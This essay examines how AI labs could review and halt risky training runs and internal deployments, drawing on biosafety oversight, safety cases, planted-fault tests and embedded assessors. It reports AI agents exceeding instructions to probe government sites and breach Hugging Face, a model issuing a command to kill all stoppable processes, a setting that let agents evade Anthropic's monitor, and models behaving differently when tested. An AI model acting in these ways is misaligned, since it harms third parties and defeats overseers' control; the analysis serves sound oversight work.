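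Days before OpenAI announced its pause, Anthropic said it would not need to stop work on its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report, Axios reported. Both companies could have been right, since their models and safeguards differed, but each was judging its own models and safeguards. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI director, said that pacing development meant labs giving themselves "enough time" to meet reasonable safety standards. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety non-profit Fathom, thought how long such efforts lasted would depend on market pressure and on how hard it was to verify alignment inside the company.

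OpenAI paused training again on 25 September, hours after disclosing that its agents had gone beyond their instructions while searching federal websites (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites in unexpected ways*). The company expected to have to pause again. The website incidents dated from the summer, which suggests that OpenAI restarted its largest run on 28 August before it had finished examining what its agents had already done, though not that the restart caused new harm.

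### Who could stop the work

The decisions fall into a rough pattern:

| Decision | Who made it |
|---|---|
| **Let the evaluation continue, 27 June** | Responders on call |
| **Repair the service and resume, 5–7 July** | Incident responders, whose leaders did not know about the message board |
| **Stop the evaluation, 19–20 July** | Responders, followed by a company-wide response |
| **Pause training and hold back Astra, July–August** | The company, partly under its framework for severe risks |
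| **Restart the largest run, 28 August** | The company, which has named no person or panel |
| **Pause after a severe alert, since August** | The safety, security and research teams that the monitor pages |

Local staff let the work continue, and the company stopped it. A central panel would not necessarily have done better in June. People close to the work had the crucial information first, and the leaders who might have ordered a wider stop did not have it. A panel that met once a week could easily have stayed as uninformed as those leaders.

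In response, OpenAI is writing central rules on which behaviour staff must escalate, which teams must respond, and who can stop a run or approve a restart. The teams that receive the most severe alerts can end an experiment themselves, and should pause it unless they can dismiss the alert within 30 minutes.

That rule matters most when nobody is sure whether an alert is real. In an invented example, monitors raise 100 severe alerts, five of them real. Within 30 minutes, the teams confirm one real danger and dismiss 59 false alarms, leaving 40 alerts unresolved, four of them real. Pausing by default would stop the four dangerous runs, which would otherwise continue, but it would also interrupt 36 harmless ones. Preventing a break-in at another company would usually justify losing a few hours of training.

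The rule might also have changed the decision on 27 June. The responders knew what had caused the alert, but an alert with a known cause is not necessarily a false positive. If agents really are crossing a boundary, tracing the activity to a known test confirms the alert.

Speed matters too. OpenAI aims to send an alert within 30 minutes of its monitors detecting a concern, so an hour could pass before a team has to pause the work. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report, says OpenAI can then halt a research model's output within 35 seconds of an instruction. The agents did much of their damage at Hugging Face within 13 hours, so an hour's delay would have left time to prevent most of it. Faster agents would require a shorter deadline, and OpenAI eventually wants its monitoring system to shut down severe cases without waiting for a person.

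Monitoring is expensive. OpenAI estimates that it uses about 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models. A lab under pressure to save money may monitor only its most important models, and a prototype that nobody plans to sell could be among the first it stops monitoring.

The rules also work only if people feel able to use them. OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, two of whom had worked on the Hugging Face investigation. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to the company's oversight bodies, Korbak, Wang and Balesni say that the way OpenAI handled their dismissal made former colleagues afraid to speak openly. They deny being the source of a leak to the press. This is one side of a dispute, but OpenAI should find out whether staff share this fear, because frightened researchers may not report the next odd thing they see.

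### How biologists review dangerous experiments

Biologists have dealt with a similar problem for half a century, because an experiment can cause harm long before it leads to a product. In 1974, leading researchers called for a halt to some experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. NIH set up a central panel, the Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee, and in 1976 it issued safety guidelines.

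As scientists gained experience without the accidents they had feared, NIH handed most decisions to institutional biosafety committees, which review experiments at each research institution. Under NIH's guidelines, a few kinds of experiment still need approval from its director as well as the local committee, such as deliberately making a microbe resistant to a drug in a way that could make the disease it causes harder to control. Many other experiments need only the local committee's approval. For some lower-risk experiments, researchers only have to notify the committee when they start, and many experiments are exempt.

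This system sets the tier of review by the experiment instead of the product. Each local committee must also have at least five members, including two with no other connection to the institution. An AI lab could put the same kind of outsiders on a committee that reviews training runs.

The central panel continued to review human gene therapy trials but lost its power to approve them in 1997. NIH ended the panel's review of individual trials in 2019 because it considered the field mature enough to leave to local committees, ethics boards and the FDA, whose work the panel was partly duplicating.

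An AI lab could likewise review a new kind of experiment centrally at first, then let the teams review it themselves once they had a good record. But that record may not carry over to the next model. Biologists could learn how dangerous a procedure was by repeating it many times, but a new AI model may be able to do things in a familiar test that no earlier model could. The lab would therefore have to return some experiments to central review when models' abilities jump.

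In 2017, the US health department created another panel for the most dangerous work. It reviews proposed research that could create, transfer or use enhanced pathogens that could cause a pandemic. The agency that would fund a project decides whether to refer it. By early 2023, the panel had reviewed only three projects. GAO found that year that the department had not given funders a clear standard for deciding which projects they could "reasonably" expect to fall under the policy. It is therefore unclear whether only three projects qualified or whether funders did not refer others that did.

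A 2024 White House policy would have required researchers and their institutions to identify dangerous work, then send the most worrying category to the federal department funding it. The policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. The day before, President Trump signed an order that suspended federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research", meaning certain work that makes pathogens more harmful or easier to spread. The order gave the White House science office 120 days to revise or replace the 2024 policy. That deadline passed in September 2025 without a new policy.

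In the meantime, NIH asked institutions to search their own grants for work that the order covered. The government had made the decision to suspend research centrally, but it relied on the people who would lose funding to identify the work to suspend. The order also tied the suspension to a policy that nobody had yet written. OpenAI cleared research workloads one at a time, which gave staff a clearer way to restart, although the company judged its own compliance with requirements it had set.

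Most of these federal rules apply only to institutions or projects that receive federal money. AI labs pay for most of their own research, so a government that wanted to copy the system would need another way to make them comply.

### Stanford's review before funding

Stanford University also uses grant funding to make researchers consider harm early. Its Ethics and Society Review covers dangers to society, which IRBs do not usually consider because they focus on the people taking part in a study. Researchers who apply to participating grant programmes write a statement describing how their project could harm society and what they will do about it. A panel of academics from several fields discusses the statement with them, and they cannot receive the grant until they finish the process.

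Michael Bernstein and colleagues at Stanford reported in 2021 on the panel's first year, when it reviewed 41 proposals for AI research. Every researcher they surveyed was willing to use the process again, and 58% thought it had influenced the design of their project, though the survey was small and the plausible range for that figure was 37% to 77%. The panel most often raised harm to minority groups, the need to involve more of the people affected, possible misuse, and unrepresentative data.

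These figures measure what researchers thought of the review and don't show that it prevented any harm. Researchers who want another grant may also rate the panel favorably because it will review them again. Still, a researcher can change a project much more easily at this stage than after finishing it.

An AI lab could withhold computing power from large training runs until they are approved, much as Stanford withholds grant money from research projects. The system that allocates processors would reject any large run without a recorded approval, so a team could not start one and complete the paperwork later.

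### What AI labs could require before training and internal use

Stix and colleagues also looked at the rules in other dangerous fields, especially those for biological agents, new chemicals and pesticides, because harm from these can spread quickly and be hard to reverse. They found that these rules often limit who may handle a dangerous material inside an organisation, as well as who may buy it.

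Under one proposal, AI companies would create an Internal Deployment Team and an Internal Deployment Overseeing Board to supervise decisions about internal use and enforce company rules through technical monitoring and human review. Each staff member's level of access would depend on what they needed. Before internal deployment, the company would write an account of the system's abilities, test results and safeguards for selected staff and government agencies.

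The team and the board would need clearly separate jobs, or each might leave the hard decisions to the other. For Heron, the team could watch how staff used the model and stop anything alarming, while the board decided whether more staff should have access. The lab should also define internal deployment broadly enough to include use by a few people. Only a few people at OpenAI used the prototype behind the Hugging Face incident, so a board that reviewed only models used by most of the staff would have missed it.

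The September 2026 guidelines on safety documents from OpenAI would introduce a check even earlier, before a frontier reinforcement-learning run continues. Safety cases were not a new idea, since *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) had already suggested using them for decisions about internal deployment. 卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese news report, describes how the process would work:

- The documents cover how the team trains the model to behave, how it contains the model and how it monitors the run.
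- Someone from another team writes a dissent report that looks for holes in the argument and estimates the risk independently. The training team has to reply.
- Senior leaders review the case, including a head or vice-president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist. Any one of them can veto the run.
- The senior leader in charge of the run answers for the safety case and for any incident, and this counts in their performance review.
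- If nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert in time, the run pauses automatically.

OpenAI was still putting these guidelines into practice when it published them. If the company follows them, training runs will face a stricter approval rule than releases do under its 2025 framework, because the Safety Advisory Group can only advise on releases. The dissent report may be the most useful addition, because three leaders who read the same favourable document are likely to share its mistakes, and a critic from another team may bring different evidence.

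Writing a convincing safety case for AI is hard because training may give a model abilities that did not exist when the team wrote the argument, whereas engineers know most of what an aircraft can do. OpenAI admits that this makes it difficult to match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power.

Approval before the run might not have prevented the Hugging Face incident either. OpenAI had tested its containment and believed it worked, so the reviewers could reasonably have accepted that part of the safety case. Another guideline would have been more useful. It requires staff who discover something that could invalidate a safety case, such as a new security flaw, to immediately start a plan to pause all training that depends on that case. The team that saw agents on the internet in late May had found evidence of this kind.

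Anthropic ran a 24-hour test before wide internal use of Claude Mythos Preview. The test missed the most worrying behaviours, so after a model passes such a test, a lab should let only a few more people use it under close watch, then widen access in steps. The research leaders who reviewed the results also have much to gain from a powerful new model. Requiring the head of safety to approve internal use, as OpenAI's guidelines do for training, would reduce that conflict of interest.

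A lab that adopts all these checks may lose time to rivals that do not. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), an AI-assisted news summary, OpenAI wants developers to agree on limits that none of them would exceed without showing adequate safeguards. The proposal does not specify where the first limit would be or how a lab would pass the check.

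A lab could let Heron's team start routine runs that an approved safety case already covers. The central panel would have to approve the first run expected to produce a much more capable model, any test with safeguards removed, and the expansion of access from a few testers to the whole staff. Anyone who saw Heron cross a boundary could stop it, but only a named person outside the team could restart it, after asking every group involved what they had seen. At OpenAI, someone with that duty could have heard about the May sightings before the evaluations resumed on 7 July.

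## Testing whether the review catches failures

A lab that adopts these checks still has to find out whether they work. A lab with a poor review can go years without a disaster, so the number of disasters is not a reliable measure.

### Why a clean record proves little

Suppose a lab has made 30 releases and none has caused serious harm. If every release has the same chance p of causing serious harm, the chance of 30 in a row without any is (1 − p)³⁰, which falls to 5% when p is about 10%. The lab therefore can't rule out, with the usual 95% confidence, that nearly one release in ten will cause serious harm.

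Under the statistical rule of three, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/n after n cases without a failure. A lab would therefore need about 300 releases without a disaster to show that its disaster rate is below 1%.

Even then, the lack of failures may not be due to the review. If 2% of proposed releases are dangerous, as in the earlier example, a lab that approved everything would have a 55% chance (0.98³⁰) of making 30 releases with no dangerous ones. The rule also assumes that the releases are alike and that somebody would notice a failure. Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, point out that Anthropic has reported hacking incidents during its own tests that at first went undetected.

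### Planting faults

A lab can learn faster by planting a known fault and seeing whether reviewers find it, as government investigators did when they submitted a fictitious medical device to Coast IRB. In the file for the imaginary model Heron, someone could replace the results of a safeguard test with those of an older version, or change a summary so it no longer matches the test log. A person outside the review keeps a sealed list of the planted faults, and the release system blocks the release of anything that still contains one.

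If reviewers find 16 of 20 planted faults, their estimated catch rate is 80%, but the plausible range is about 58% to 92%. Finding 80 of 100 would narrow that range to about 71% to 87%. The lab should mix in files without planted faults, because otherwise a reviewer who objected to everything would get a perfect score. Reviewers should also have to name the fault, since blocking a release for an unrelated reason doesn't count as finding it.

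Planted faults test a review only for failures that people have thought of. A panel might spot every altered test result and still approve a model that behaves well because it detects that it is being tested. Reviewers may also work harder during an exercise they know about, so planting a few faults throughout the year will give a more realistic result than running one big test.

Planting faults is harder when teams review their own work. The people who tested Heron remember the results, so they would notice an altered figure immediately, but that wouldn't show they could find their own mistakes. For them, the fault has to go into a test copy of the system before their final checks. It could be a changed setting that lets some messages skip a classifier.

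### Two separate reviews of the same release

A lab can estimate how many faults nobody has found by having the central panel and the team review the same release separately. The arithmetic is the same as for the two hospital teams that analysed antibiotic treatment. Suppose the panel finds 12 faults in Heron, the team finds 10, and 6 are the same. The panel found 6 of the team's 10 faults, which suggests that it finds about 60% of all faults. If its 12 faults are 60% of the total, the total is 20:

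N = (12 × 10) / 6 = 20

Together the panel and the team found 12 + 10 − 6 = 16 different faults, so an estimated 4 remain unseen.

This calculation assumes that a fault on one list is no more likely than any other fault to be on the second list. When both reviews miss faults for the same reason, that assumption fails and the estimate is too low. Suppose Heron has 10 more faults that would appear only in tests nobody ran. Neither review can find them, so the lists and the estimate stay the same, but 14 faults remain unseen instead of 4.

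Conversations between reviewers also lower the estimate. If the team found two of the six shared faults only because a panel member had mentioned them, it would have found 8 faults on its own, 4 of which the panel also found. The estimate would then have been 12 × 8 / 4 = 24 faults, 8 of them unseen.

The estimate can also be too high. If the panel looks mainly for help with weapons and the team looks mainly for problems in the product, their lists will barely overlap even if both do a good job. Somebody also has to check that each fault is real and decide whether two descriptions refer to the same one. With numbers this small, a single decision can change the estimate considerably. Counting five matches instead of six would raise the estimate of unseen faults from 4 to 7, and counting seven would lower it to about 2. A lab should combine the results of many releases, and treat the estimate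 as a minimum if both reviews relied on the same tests.

### Near misses, incidents and overruled advice

Near misses should be much more common than disasters. The technology news site IT Brief New Zealand describes one at OpenAI, in which a model found many stuck processes and issued a command to kill every process it was allowed to stop in that part of the system. The command timed out and did not run. A log of near misses should record what happened, what prevented the harm and whether the review had considered that kind of failure. If luck often prevented the harm, as it seems to have done here, the lab has a warning that it would not get from counting disasters.

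The number of near misses in the log is hard to interpret, because it rises both when the work becomes more dangerous and when staff become more willing to report problems. The lab can compare the log with what its automated monitors recorded to see how much goes unreported.

After an incident, the lab should establish from the review what the reviewers knew, because a missing test and an overruled warning need different remedies. Investigators need the original evidence to tell which occurred, and they may not get it. METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face breach. According to Charnock and colleagues, the investigators could not query the model involved or directly access the relevant infrastructure data, and they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable. Labs should therefore keep a copy of every review file and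 of the model version it describes.

Hindsight can also mislead investigators, since a faint warning looks obvious after an accident. To guard against this, the lab can give new reviewers the original review file for the failed release, mixed with files from releases that went well, without telling them the outcomes. If most of them also approve the failed release, the original reviewers were probably not careless, and the evidence they received is more likely to be the problem. This method covers only incidents that somebody discovers.

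Overruled objections help test the review because the release goes ahead and the lab can see what happens. When the panel objects, it should write down what it expects to go wrong and how the lab would notice. But these cases will be rare. If an executive overrules the panel six times and nothing goes wrong, the panel's objections could still be right up to 39% of the time. Executives probably also overrule the weakest objections, so the results are a poor guide to how often the objections they accept are right.

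### Compliance reviews and internal audit

A lab benefits from finding that its own review works, so outsiders have good reason to want an independent check. In a third-party compliance review, an outside organisation checks whether a company follows its own safety framework. Homewood, Williams and colleagues (2025), in *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks*, distinguish this from an adequacy review, which examines whether the framework and the company's use of it are good enough to control the risks. A compliance reviewer could confirm that the panel received Heron's test results before launch, but would not have to judge whether the tests were any good.

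The reviewer's evidence depends on what the company agrees to share. The most basic version of the review that Homewood and colleagues suggest uses only sources such as published documents and organisation charts. A reviewer who saw only the charts could pass a company whose panel never met. The most thorough version adds internal reports, staff interviews, monitoring systems and code.

Staff sometimes tell outside reviewers about problems they have not shared with senior management, but they may also censor themselves. Giving outsiders access also has risks. Homewood and colleagues describe an Amazon Web Services insider who noticed a misconfiguration during a security compliance review and later used it to access sensitive data from the bank Capital One.

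Internal auditors can judge both whether people follow a review's rules and whether the review works. Because they are there all year, they could also plant the faults and keep the sealed list. Schuett cites studies from other industries that link internal audit to stronger controls and better fraud prevention, but warns that the value of internal audit depends on whether the auditors can recognise a weak practice. An auditor with a background in finance might confirm that a test for dangerous abilities took place but not realise that it was far too easy.

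### OpenAI's embedded assessors

Embedded assessors can examine systems that outsiders normally never see. In March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its internal agents. METR found that changing a single setting made Anthropic's software misclassify agents' activity, so that activity was much less likely to be monitored. According to Charnock and colleagues, METR described the flaw as "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure.

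On 16 November 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced that Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce would work inside the company. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes OpenAI's plan for METR to search the company's largest reinforcement-learning run for misbehaviour, including failures that existing tests and monitors may have missed. METR can set its own priorities within the agreed access.

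Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months investigating whether models try to undermine their developers' control, and whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind such an attempt. Goodfire will study the models' internal workings, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's role looks a lot like contract work.

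The fourth group, Transluce, will examine how well a selection of OpenAI's tests captures behaviour such as deception. According to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, its staff will have six weeks, starting in early December. OpenAI must approve these staff and can refuse requests for more access. Sam Altman had promised "employee-like access" in September, but Transluce says its access is not comparable to that.

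Apollo cannot publish what OpenAI employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently, though Apollo can disclose that OpenAI refused. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, objected in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that no assessor could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that there were no standards yet for embedded evaluations and that it expected to deepen the relationships over time.

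Transluce also cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, which would have included the prototype behind the Hugging Face breach. The board's Safety and Security Committee will receive the full report, so directors could act on a finding that the public never sees. However, the assignments OpenAI has described cover models, tests and monitors, not how the Safety Advisory Group weighs the results, so all four assessments could go well without showing whether the group catches dangerous releases.

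Charnock and colleagues recommend continuous assessments, with detailed public reports at least every quarter. That would let assessors check whether a repair still works after the lab changes its models, which they can't do in a single six-week visit.

### The Illinois audits

From 1 January 2028, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires frontier-model developers with annual revenue above $500 million to hire an independent auditor every year. The California and New York laws have no such requirement, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*.

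The developer must give the auditor access to all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of documents it has published. The developer can require the auditor to read them on its premises and can restrict note-taking and copying. The developer must publish a summary of the findings and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it.

The audit covers compliance with one section of the Act, which requires the developer to write a safety framework, publish it and follow it. An auditor could find that a developer skipped a review required by its framework, but a developer whose framework requires only a weak review could still pass. The auditor's report must also assess the developer's internal controls in detail, including how the developer empowers the senior staff responsible for them. For that assessment, an auditor could reasonably ask for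 the results of planted-fault tests.

The developer and the auditor can't have a financial interest in each other, and the fee can't depend on the findings. But the developer chooses and pays the auditor, who may want to be hired again the following year.

### A fair trial inside one lab

A lab can't compare central with distributed review just by counting the faults each one misses. If the central panel gets the hardest cases, it may miss more faults even though it is better at finding them. Randomly assigning cases to the two kinds of review would solve this problem.

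For each release in the trial, staff who belong to neither the panel nor the team make a test copy. They plant a serious fault in a random third of the copies before the final safety checks. They then randomly assign each copy to two panel members or to two reviewers in the team. In either case, both reviewers must approve, and panel and team pairs get the same test results and the same amount of time. Otherwise, the trial could not separate the effect of using panel or team reviewers from the effects of how many must agree and how long they have.

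The staff should randomise separately for each team and type of release, so that neither arrangement gets most of the new models. Whatever the trial verdict, the real release goes through the lab's usual review without the planted fault, so the trial puts users in no extra danger.

The main measure is the share of planted faults that reviewers identify. The lab should also record false alarms on the untouched copies, any real faults that reviewers find, and how long each review takes. It should write down these measures before the test, or supporters of the losing arrangement could later pick one that favors it.

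Let p₁ and p₂ be the catch rates of the two arrangements. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, the number of faulty copies that each arrangement must review is about:

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

| True catch rates | Faulty copies for each arrangement | All copies in the trial |
|---|---|---|
| **80% and 60%** | 80 | 480 |
| **80% and 70%** | 290 | 1,740 |
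| **80% and 75%** | 1,090 | 6,540 |

A lab that reviews 1,000 releases a year, counting small changes, could finish the smallest of these trials in about six months. A lab with 30 releases a year would need 16 years, so it would have to combine its results with those of other labs. The trial's 320 untouched copies would also be enough to detect a large difference in false alarms, such as 10% under one arrangement and 21% under the other.

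Planting faults makes the trial feasible. If 2% of real releases are dangerous, a lab would need about 8,000 releases to get 160 dangerous ones, and it still wouldn't know for certain which they were.

This design would miss changes that develop slowly. Developers who know that a panel will review everything may gradually stop looking for problems themselves, but this is less likely if the lab randomly chooses who reviews each release. To measure that effect, the lab would have to move whole teams from one arrangement to the other for months at a time. With 30 teams to compare, it could probably detect only a very large difference.
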